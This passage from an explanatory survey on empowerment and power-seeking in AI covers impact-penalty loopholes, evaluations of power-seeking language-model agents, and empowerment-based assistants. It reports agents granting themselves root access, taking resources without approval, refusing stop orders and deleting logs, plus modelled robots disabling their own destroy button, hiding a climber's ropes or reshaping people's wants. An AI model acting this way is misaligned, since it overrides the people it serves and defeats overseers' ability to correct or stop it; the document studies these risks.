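All these penalties measure what the agent itself could do, so an agent that can build or recruit other agents has a loophole. Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal is to press a red button eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable value for that goal is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Its task is to press a blue button, and the short route passes right beside the red one. If the robot takes that route, its attainable value rises to 0.9, and under the never-acted baseline it incurs a penalty for the increase of 0.47.

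If the first robot builds a second robot that walks to the blue button and ignores all further orders, the first robot is still eight steps from the red button and incurs no penalty. If the helper took orders, the first robot could have it press the red button at the next step, and the penalty would return. The penalty is therefore lowest for a helper that nobody controls, including the robot that built it. The stepwise baseline makes this loophole larger because, once the helper is running, the first robot can do nothing forever, which by definition incurs no penalty, whatever the helper does.

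A loss-only penalty is harder to escape in this way, because the agent must keep its own abilities or a helper that obeys it, but it doesn't limit gains in power. Adding the helper's abilities to the agent's would close the loophole only if the designer could define what counts as a helper. A program left running on a server might qualify, and so might a person the agent has persuaded to do something.

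### Holding power and using it

AUP can discourage a cleaning robot from carrying water into a room full of electronics, even if the robot would never use the water there, because having the water changes what the robot could do. The penalty does much less to discourage an agent from using power it already has.

Suppose a robot controls the electricity for a million houses, and its auxiliary reward is 1 point for every minute the lights are on. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing nothing is worth 100 points. If the robot cuts the power, it can still earn 99 points by restoring power a minute later, so the scaled penalty is only 0.01. The robot can then leave the houses dark without further penalty, because doing nothing is the baseline. The people in the houses can't turn the lights back on, even though the robot still can.

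### Power-seeking in language-model agents

Current tests of language models mostly record what agents do. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". They gave seven models administrator rights on a simulated Linux machine and ten tasks to do in a row. A model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor would be seeking power if it also gave itself passwordless root access.

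An AI judge looked for five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started later tasks without being asked, apparently because it had hallucinated instructions for them. Threatening models with termination if they failed too many tests didn't raise the overall rate. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which a model was explicitly told to seek power, so it could recognise obvious cases. It may have missed subtle ones, because people checked only a sample of the tasks it had judged harmless.

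The low rates also exclude refusals to obey a stop order, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately as resistance to goal modification. During the runs, they sent the models a security alert, with the correct code, ordering them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, usually as attempted manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Doubting an unexpected message can be good security practice, but counting these refusals as evading oversight would give a very different result. Even then, refusing to stop is much less serious than disempowering humanity, which Thorstad notes would follow only if an agent thought it necessary for avoiding shutdown.

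Unlike the formal definitions, the one in *SysAdmin* counts only what the models did beyond the task, not the extensive power they had from the start through their administrator rights. A model that gains new rights because its task requires them isn't seeking power under this definition, even though its attainable value rises. Deleting a command history counts as concealment even if it gives the model no new options. An empowerment estimator such as EELMA could add a measure of influence, but it couldn't determine which actions a task required.

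In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) based their main scores on the state of the machine after each run, not on an AI judge. Each of their seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without approval. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the official procedure couldn't succeed, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. In a comparison where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task cut its use from about 8% to under 1%. The shortcut's usefulness therefore affected whether the models took it, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't infer that the models wanted power.

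The largest increase came when the shortcut was the only way to finish the task, and the definitions conflict in that case. Taking another team's credits would then be necessary, so it wouldn't be power-seeking on a literal reading of *SysAdmin*'s definition. AUP would penalize the agent for the extra credits even if the finance department had approved the transfer.

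## Can AI systems be built to empower the people they serve?

An impact penalty limits what an AI system does but gives it no reason to help anyone. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed having a robot protect and raise the empowerment of the person it works with. They offered this as a replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for a 1942 science fiction story. Asimov's robots must not harm people or let them come to harm. They must also obey orders unless doing so would break the first law, and protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the first two.

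A robot given rules in words has to decide which parts of a situation each rule covers, and connect a word like "harm" to sensors and motors that are nothing like a human body. Language models have weakened the objection that machines can't understand ordinary sentences, but Salge and Polani also point out that people who share a language still go to court over what counts as harm. Asimov's robots find readings of the laws that nobody expected, and Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) notes that these loopholes were his point. An emergency stop doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot sometimes has to act to prevent harm.

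Salge and Polani replace each law with the capacity of a channel:

| Quantity | From | To | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's senses | Protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's sensors | Obey people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors | Protect itself |

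Human empowerment falls when a person is injured or trapped, because the person can do less, so nobody has to define harm. Transfer empowerment is high when the person's actions reliably affect what the robot senses. For example, if a person has four gestures and the robot responds to each with a different movement, the channel from the gestures to the robot's sensors carries 2 bits. It would still carry 2 bits if the robot went left whenever the person pointed right, because the capacity depends only on consistency. Salge and Polani expect people to learn such responses and use them as commands, so obedience in their version means responding predictably.

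They demonstrated the quantities in small simulations. In one, a laser barrier stopped a person but couldn't hurt the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then walk past. This gave the robot a reason to block the laser only when the person was close enough to cross. Human empowerment was low when the robot stood right beside the person, because it got in the way.

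In another simulation, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it came too close to a person. Robot empowerment was zero within that distance, so a robot driven only by robot empowerment would keep away from people. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher at the edge of that distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping forward. The two quantities conflict there because the robot loses control over whether it moves as the person gains it.

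Salge had also worked with Christian Guckelsberger on a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion acted on a weighted sum of similar quantities. When enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then killed the enemies. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to put its own safety before a human's, though the player may be better off with a live companion. In a version where the player could shoot the companion, it kept out of the line of fire. Its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so the designers had to add an assumption that the player wouldn't kill it.

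Salge and Polani do not present this as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they admit several gaps. The robot must recognise people and have a model of what they can do and perceive. The calculation is slow, and the horizon has to be short. A ban on pollution, for example, restricts people today but may keep more options open for decades. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead would count only the restriction.

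It is also unclear how to weigh the three quantities. If human empowerment always came first, the other two would rarely matter, because the robot could nearly always find some small way to increase human empowerment. Salge and Polani conjecture, but did not test, that a long enough time horizon would remove the problem, since a broken or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later. The one physical robot they describe followed a person while avoiding tight spaces, but it used only its own empowerment, and its designers had programmed the following behavior separately.

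### The case for not guessing goals

Most research on assistive machines starts with the question of what the person wants. In an assistance game, a standard formal model, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, and the machine learns about it from the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a true utility function that the machine can identify, whereas people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't always reveal them.

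An assistant that guesses a person's goal wrongly can be worse than no help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The robot infers that the person wants to go through door B, but they want door C. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C, would not add to their empowerment. If the person can also stay put, opening B and C gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for B alone.

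Du and colleagues also want to leave people in charge of their own actions. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry someone to the other end or move the objects so that the person can walk there. Either may get them there, but moving the objects lets the person change their mind on the way.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques base a similar argument on the theory of power-seeking. If agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and open options, a helper who provides those means will probably be useful whatever the goal. They cite the theorems of Turner and colleagues in support, but concede that there is no guarantee in the worst case.

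Averaging over possible goals makes more sense for designing an AI system that helps people than for predicting what a trained system will do, because the helper may not know what a person wants. But the designer still has to choose which goals to average over.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues built what they believe was the first system to use empowerment with real people. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, trains an assistant on its ordinary reward plus a constant times the person's estimated empowerment.

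They first tested it on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. It simulated 1,000 random trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks. They compared this assistant with one that inferred the goal from the person's movements. Each result below gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, followed by the average number of steps in successful trials.

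| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers goal from every square | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference was faster when it worked, but when it failed, the assistant had pushed a block onto the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about their goal, so both stayed stuck until time ran out. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment would have moved the block. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that an assistant infers goals when it can do so reliably and otherwise keeps the person's options open.

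Estimating empowerment was too slow for an assistant that had to learn alongside a person, so for their user study Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final states in a few random simulations. Variance is a rough substitute for channel capacity. Suppose one agent can reliably reach either of two points 10 metres apart, while another can reliably reach any of 11 points in a line, spaced 10 centimetres apart. The first agent has a much higher variance (25 square metres, compared with 0.1) but less empowerment (1 bit, compared with 3.46). Random wind would also raise an agent's variance without giving it any control. They acknowledge that the substitute assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

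In the study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override their commands but couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on landing success alone and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

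The bonus produced a copilot that slowed and steadied the craft. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary copilot, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that they had gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters. The variance couldn't reflect this tradeoff because it measured how far the lander could travel, regardless of who was steering. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot ignored the pilot and hovered.

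### Learning from observation

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. To calculate another agent's empowerment, the helper would need to know which actions that agent could take and simulate their results. They therefore used three substitutes, which they call measures of choice:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the other agent, called the leader, could be in after a given number of steps.
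- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state at that time.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action.

If a leader takes each of four corridors equally often, its discrete choice is 4 and both entropies are 2 bits. If it takes the left-hand corridor 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, discrete choice is still 4 but both entropies fall to 1.36 bits, even though all four corridors are still open. The entropies therefore measure what the leader does more than what it could do. Entropic choice also includes randomness that the agent doesn't control, so the screen with 16 random pictures would score 4 bits.

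The helper's movements also change the state of the world, so it could raise entropic choice by moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by treating the helper's actions as already known when they calculate the leader's entropy. In one of their tests, a door between the leader and an apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In three kinds of environment, all with artificial agents as leaders, their helpers performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

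*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces potential empowerment with effective empowerment. Much like the EELMA estimator, its contrastive method learns one score that takes the person's action into account and another that leaves it out. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two.

Suppose an assistant and a person are cooking, and the person reaches for an onion. If this raises the probability of onion soup a minute later from 0.2 to 0.8, the assistant gets a reward of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant was going to make the soup anyway, the person's action doesn't change that probability, and the reward is 0. In the paper's kitchen game, Overcooked, the trained assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full.

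The method did about as well as Assistance via Empowerment on the original grid with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. On harder grids with up to ten blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In Overcooked, the person was a program trained to imitate recorded human players. The scores are average rewards:

| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Inferred reward | Assistance via Empowerment | Random actions |
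|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method scored between 21% and 40% higher than random actions, which are the most informative comparison because neither of the other methods clearly beat them in any kitchen. The researchers did not test the method with real cooks, who would find it tedious because it has to observe their actions and learn by trial and error.

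### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long block of code and then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

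Their method, called Empower, needs only a collection of finished programs:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the actual continuation is, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, given only the text so far.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose combined probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

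The threshold is 2^−η, where η is a number of bits that the designer chooses. An assistant trained with a small η stops early. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i", and the program continues with a loop that runs n times. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next piece | Probability | Combined probability | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| range | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
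| ( | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| n | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| ): | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| Start of the first instruction in the loop | 0.10 | 0.04 | 4.82 |

With η = 0.32, the value used in the main simulations, the training example ends after the bracket, so the programmer decides how many times the loop runs. With η = 4, the example also includes n and ends before the first instruction inside the loop.

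The link to empowerment is an inequality. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the future text can't exceed the entropy of that token:

I(next token; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

Ellis and colleagues estimate this entropy from a single sample, as the negative logarithm of the probability of the token in the program. If a token is almost certain, the programmer exerts almost no influence by typing it. The assistant can therefore type it instead, so the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice matters.

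The approximation is rough. Low entropy guarantees low effective empowerment, but a high-entropy choice can still be unimportant. A programmer who is equally likely to pick any of 20 names for a variable makes a choice with 4.3 bits of entropy, but the name has no effect on what the program does. Effective empowerment also differs from potential empowerment. A programmer who nearly always writes the same line could still have written something else, but the method lets the assistant fill in that line.

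Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with language models in the role of the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. They used 554 competition problems and counted a solution only if it passed every test. The alternatives included untrained assistants, with and without a limit on length, and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. This table gives the success rate with Empower, followed by that of the best alternative:

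| Assistant | Gemma 3 27B as programmer | Llama 3.3 70B as programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6%, 7.0% | 28.2%, 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8%, 10.1% | 21.8%, 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0%, 10.1% | 24.9%, 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six combinations, although its lead of two percentage points for Qwen3 8B with the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. It also came first on a score that discounts correct programs by how much text the programmer had to read and write. A correct program that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 counts as 0.86 of a success.

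These results call for caution for two reasons. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, so the assistant learned from the same programmer it would later help. Ellis and colleagues also did not compare the results with a simulated programmer working alone. Since the programmers were much larger models than the assistants, Empower may have done better partly by interfering less.

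In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python exercises. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant used Empower with η = 4, a setting that people in a pilot study tended to prefer. The other was the same model without training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
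|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant. More people also found Empower's suggestions relevant (61%), but this could have been chance. People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant, and accepted about 17 per person from Empower, compared with 21 from the other. Empower's advantage was that people had less to read and undo. Some of that may have come from its suggestions being shorter, but length alone can't explain the simulated results, where assistants limited to ten tokens did worse than Empower. The reported measures don't include whether people solved the exercises more often or faster.

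### Usefulness without a test of safety

There is reasonably good evidence that these assistants are useful for narrow tasks, and it is strongest where the designers had already limited what the assistant could do. The copilot could only fire thrusters, and the coding assistant could only offer text. Neither had a chance to acquire resources, mislead the person, prevent anyone from switching it off or affect a bystander.

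Ellis and colleagues recognise that someone could train an assistant to empower itself and so seek power, but they say their methods don't pose this risk because the methods focus on collaboration. Empower's good behaviour is weak evidence that empowerment is a good objective for more capable systems, because the trained assistant imitates stretches of text that the algorithm selected in advance and doesn't search for ways to raise anyone's empowerment. An agent that does search can find results its designers didn't intend, such as the interface full of useless controls described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues.

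The stopping rule also becomes more dangerous if the assistant acts instead of making suggestions. Ellis and colleagues propose that future assistants could automatically take any action the person would predictably take. Suppose a manager approves 99 of every 100 payments, and the assistant can't tell which one the manager would stop. An approval then has a probability of 0.99 and carries about 0.01 bits of information, far below either value of η. The assistant would approve every payment, including the one the manager would have stopped.

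Salge and Polani came closest to a safety test with the robot that switched off near people. The robot's own empowerment was higher when it stayed out of their reach. Whether human or transfer empowerment would reliably outweigh this depends on the weights and the horizon, which they left open. Heitzig and Potham adopt the working hypothesis that an objective which ignores people's actual goals is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. They support it with a theoretical analysis of simple situations and leave the experiments to a companion paper.

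## What goes wrong when an AI system maximises a person's empowerment?

An AI system may raise someone's empowerment in a way that the person would hate. A comment on Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) gives an extreme case. The AI forces a person to sit at a box that encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the box has 32 keys and accepts 100 keystrokes, the person has 500 bits of empowerment but no idea what to type to get anything they want. The commenter adds that people may also prefer less power, for example so that they can't destroy the sun with a typo.

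Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, noticed a related flaw. Some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the money counts as already yours when power is measured by channel capacity. A practical measure has to account for what a person could feasibly work out, as Heitzig and Potham's individual power does.

### Menus that are too long

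Even useful options can be too numerous. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot decides how many options to offer, and each option satisfies a different goal. Suppose the person is w times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With k options, they pick correctly with probability w/(w + k − 1), so their individual power is

I = log₂ [k · (w/(w + k − 1))^ζ],

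where ζ is the exponent that makes the measure favour reliable goals. Power is greatest when k = (w − 1)/(ζ − 1). With w = 21 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 20 options.

| Options | Chance of picking correctly | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 1.82 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 20 | 53% | 2.46 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 18% | 1.61 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot maximising empowerment would keep adding options to a person's menu, because mistakes don't reduce channel capacity. A robot maximising individual power would stop at 20 options, but the person would then pick wrongly almost half the time. More careful people would do no better, because the robot would give them longer menus. The error rate depends on the exponent used in the power measure. An exponent of 5 would cut the menu to 5 options and the error rate to 16%, while with an exponent of 1 the robot would never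 stop adding options.

### Orders, confirmations and promises

People also make mistakes when they give orders. In another example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many times in a row it must hear the same order before it acts. If the orders differ, the person and the robot start again. The person's discount factor is 0.99 per order.

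| Orders needed | Chance that the robot does the right thing | Goal-attainment capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. A second confirmation would prevent most of the remaining mistakes, but the delay would outweigh that benefit. A robot maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

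Heitzig and Potham's robot also has a reason to make promises it can't break. Suppose the robot would always collect a person from the station, but the person thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will come. They take a bus instead, which gets them home on time 70% of the time. If the robot binds itself to come, the person can skip the bus and get home on time every day. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person, the robot can do no better than commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. Since it could rarely explain a complicated policy in full, it would have to choose which parts to promise.

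### Dependence and the off-switch

A robot's help raises a person's power even if the person forgets how to manage without it, as might happen if the robot does everything for them instead of spending some of its time teaching them.

| | Power while the robot works | Power while it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| Teaches | 8 bits | 7 bits |

A robot that expects never to break down will do everything for the person instead of teaching them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it will sometimes fail. If it maximised the average number of bits, it would teach only if it expected to be broken more than a third of the time. Their own objective gives extra weight to periods of low power. With that objective's aversion parameters set to 1, the robot minimises the average of 2^−I, where I is the number of bits, and teaches if it expects to be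 broken more than 2.4% of the time.

Dependence also makes it harder to switch a system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but no workable alternative to it. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, people who retain the necessary expertise, and tested procedures for changing over.

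A robot that accounts for how much power a person would lose without its help may protect itself to preserve that power. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because they can choose whether to use it. However, the person loses the robot's help temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it. For most settings of the model, the robot lets the person pause it but disables the destroy button.

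In the simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. The robot allows pausing if it expects to be paused less than about one-eleventh of the time. The approximation implies that a robot that expects to be paused 5% of the time leaves the destroy button working only if the chance of someone pressing the button is below about 1 in 1,000 per step.

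The result about pausing is weaker than it looks. The proof weights a state with x bits by x to a negative power, but the paper's objective weights it by 2 to a negative multiple of x. Under the stated objective, with the aversion parameters at 1 and the robot's help worth 10 bits, the robot allows pausing only if it expects to be paused less than about 1 step in 1,000. If its help were worth 2 bits, the limit would be about 1 step in 3, so the robot is less willing to let people stop it the more they depend on it.

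This matters for shutdown because the robot estimates its own usefulness. If its model of the world is wrong, it may calculate that people would be worse off without it when they urgently need to destroy it. The robot keeps the destroy button working only when it expects nobody to press it, which makes the button a poor safeguard. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance of becoming corrupted, after which its objective would count human power as negative. That should give it a reason to keep the button working, though they don't rework the example to check. They are also unsure whether resisting destruction is undesirable, since the robot resists only when doing so increases human power by their measure.

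### Protection that overrides consent

Suppose a climber could do any of 64 other things today, which gives them 6 bits. The option to climb adds 0.02 bits. If they go, they have a 1% chance of dying, which would leave them with 0 bits from then on, so the climb lowers their average power on every later day by 0.06 bits. An AI system that maximises the total number of bits over all days would therefore try to prevent the climb, for example by hiding the ropes. Heitzig and Potham's objective, with the same parameters as before, would treat the risk as a loss of 0.7 bits a day. The climber's consent affects the calculation only through the probability that they will go, so the AI system has more reason to stop a climber who is more determined.

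In the comments on Cannell's essay, JenniferRM raised the hardest case, someone who decides to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell accepted that a system maximising only that person's empowerment would never support a decision to give up, and considered this an advantage, arguing that most suicidal people would choose relief from their suffering if they could get it. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia. Cannell's argument is a good reason to offer relief first, but it doesn't show that a person's settled decision should count for nothing.

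JenniferRM proposed that an AI should offer people ways to empower themselves and never act without their permission. This rule about consent protects the climber, but it has to be added because no measure of power contains it.

### Options that people want to spend

Some safe choices use up a person's options. Someone whose savings would buy any one of 16 things has 4 bits of power, and loses them all by buying a piano. Landing also uses up options, because a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else, so Du and colleagues' lunar-lander copilot hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell replied that a longer horizon would help, since a lander with limited fuel will crash if it never lands.

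Individual power is a partial answer because it accounts for what the robot will actually do. If the robot never allowed a purchase, the person couldn't attain any of the 16 goals, so their power would fall at once. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot would eventually obey an irreversible order. In the confirmation example, however, they assume that the robot has promised to obey and that its objective counts only the person's present power. If the objective also counted the person's later power, the robot would have a reason to delay.

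### Do long-run interests converge on having options?

Cannell argues that these conflicts are mostly short-term. Whatever people want in the distant future, they will usually do well to gain health, knowledge, money and allies first. The further ahead they plan, the more alike their best plans become. Cannell claims that as the discount factor approaches 1, the plans that maximise a person's power converge with those that best serve the person's true values. If so, a safe AI would only need to empower people. It would not need a detailed model of their values, which could contain errors and would go out of date as people changed.

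Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objected in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) that people want fun, love and relief from suffering for their own sake, and use power to get them. An AI that values only people's power would not want them to "cash in" that power for the things they care about.

Suppose someone in chronic pain can reach 8 places, and a drug would end the pain but leave them too drowsy to reach more than 4. Taking the drug lowers their empowerment by 1 bit, and the relief doesn't raise it. Adding "free of pain" to a list of goals that contains the 8 places doesn't solve the problem, because taking the drug still lowers their individual power from 3 bits to 2.3.

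The convergence argument works better for means than for ends. Suppose one person wants to create a garden and another wants to build a concert hall. For nine years, both do best to earn and save, so an AI that doesn't know their goals can help them equally well. In the tenth year, one should buy land and the other should hire an architect, but an AI that values only options would favour more saving for both. Tarsney showed that even the means can differ when gaining some options requires giving up others.

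Cannell replied with two proposals. The first is to have the AI learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment only for the long term. Byrnes thought that if the AI learned those values well enough, the empowerment part would be unnecessary or even harmful. The second is to have the AI maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, so that its objective wouldn't depend on how they used their power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the specific problem of an AI that never lets people use up their power. But someone would have to choose the date, and until then the AI would still oppose any use of power that would leave people with less on that date.

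### Influence on what people want

An AI that can't stop people from using up their power might change them so that they no longer want to. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Cannell's essay, compared people's values to rivers that all run into the same ocean. Whatever someone valued at first, an AI maximising their empowerment would prefer them to end up wanting power for itself. Byrnes described two things an AI might do on a Monday. It could gather resources to give the person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash the person into gathering them more effectively. Both could leave the person with more power, so it isn't clear how the formula would distinguish between them.

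Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would find it easier to create wealth itself than to brainwash someone into doing so, and that it would have to preserve people's identity to empower them. Steiner answered that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything the constraint allowed. In Byrnes's example, an AI might introduce contracts that manage cooperation better than trust does, and then remove people's capacity for friendship because it would no longer serve any purpose.

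Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising an AI for leaving people with false beliefs about how others will behave. This would discourage one kind of manipulation, but an AI can also change what someone wants without telling them anything false.

### Evidence from real conversations

People already ask AI assistants to make judgements and choices for them. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers used AI classifiers to look for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, summarised the rates of severe cases:

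| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms that strangers are conspiring against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user lets the assistant decide whether a partner is "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user sends the assistant's messages to a partner word for word | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

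These figures measure potential harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what someone values or does next. *Who's in Charge?* found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and signs in 0.018% that they had acted in ways they regretted. Some users said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. The true rates are probably higher, since people may not notice the harm or return to report it.

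To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of positive ratings than average. When there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings were below average if the harm involved value judgements or actions, which users often regretted, but above average if users had come to believe something false. Ratings were therefore least useful as a warning when users didn't know that anything had gone wrong. They also don't show whether the same users would have preferred a different answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical.

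The study supports the worry about training assistants to please people, but it doesn't show that maximising a formal measure of power would be better. Someone who sends the assistant's message word for word could still have written their own, so their potential empowerment is unchanged. Their effective empowerment might fall, because the message depends less on what they would have chosen to write. But it would also fall if they delegated a letter they didn't care about.

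The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random.

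## How should power be measured and shared among several people and machines?

Ann is in a yard with 4 places to stand, one of them beside a heavy gate. The field beyond the gate has 12 more places, but lifting the gate takes two people, so Ann's power depends on her neighbour Ben.

| What Ben does | Places Ann can reach | Empowerment | Average best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps whenever she wants to pass | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |
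| Ignores her | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Always drives her back to the same corner | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Ann and the gate are the same in every row. Her empowerment is undefined until Ben's behavior is specified, because the probability of each outcome depends on what he does. If Ben helps at random half the time, and a failed attempt leaves Ann at the gate, her empowerment is about 2.7 bits.

The same is true of the weighted sum that guided the dungeon-game companion, a method that Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton called coupled empowerment maximisation in 2016. Each character's score depends on what the other is expected to do. Suppose fighting leaves the companion with 2 bits of empowerment and the player with 4, while fleeing leaves the companion with 4 and the player with 1. If we ignore the player's influence over the companion, the companion fights when the weights are equal (6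 against 5) and flees when its own empowerment counts double (9 against 8).

### When everyone seeks empowerment

If Ben is also trying to raise his own empowerment, his actions and Ann's depend on each other. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, look for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. They treat the other agents' actions as extra noise in each agent's channel. An agent whose signal is 15 times as strong as the sensor noise has 2 bits of empowerment on its own. If a neighbour's actions add interference 4 times as strong as the sensor noise, the agent's empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 15/5) = 1 bit.

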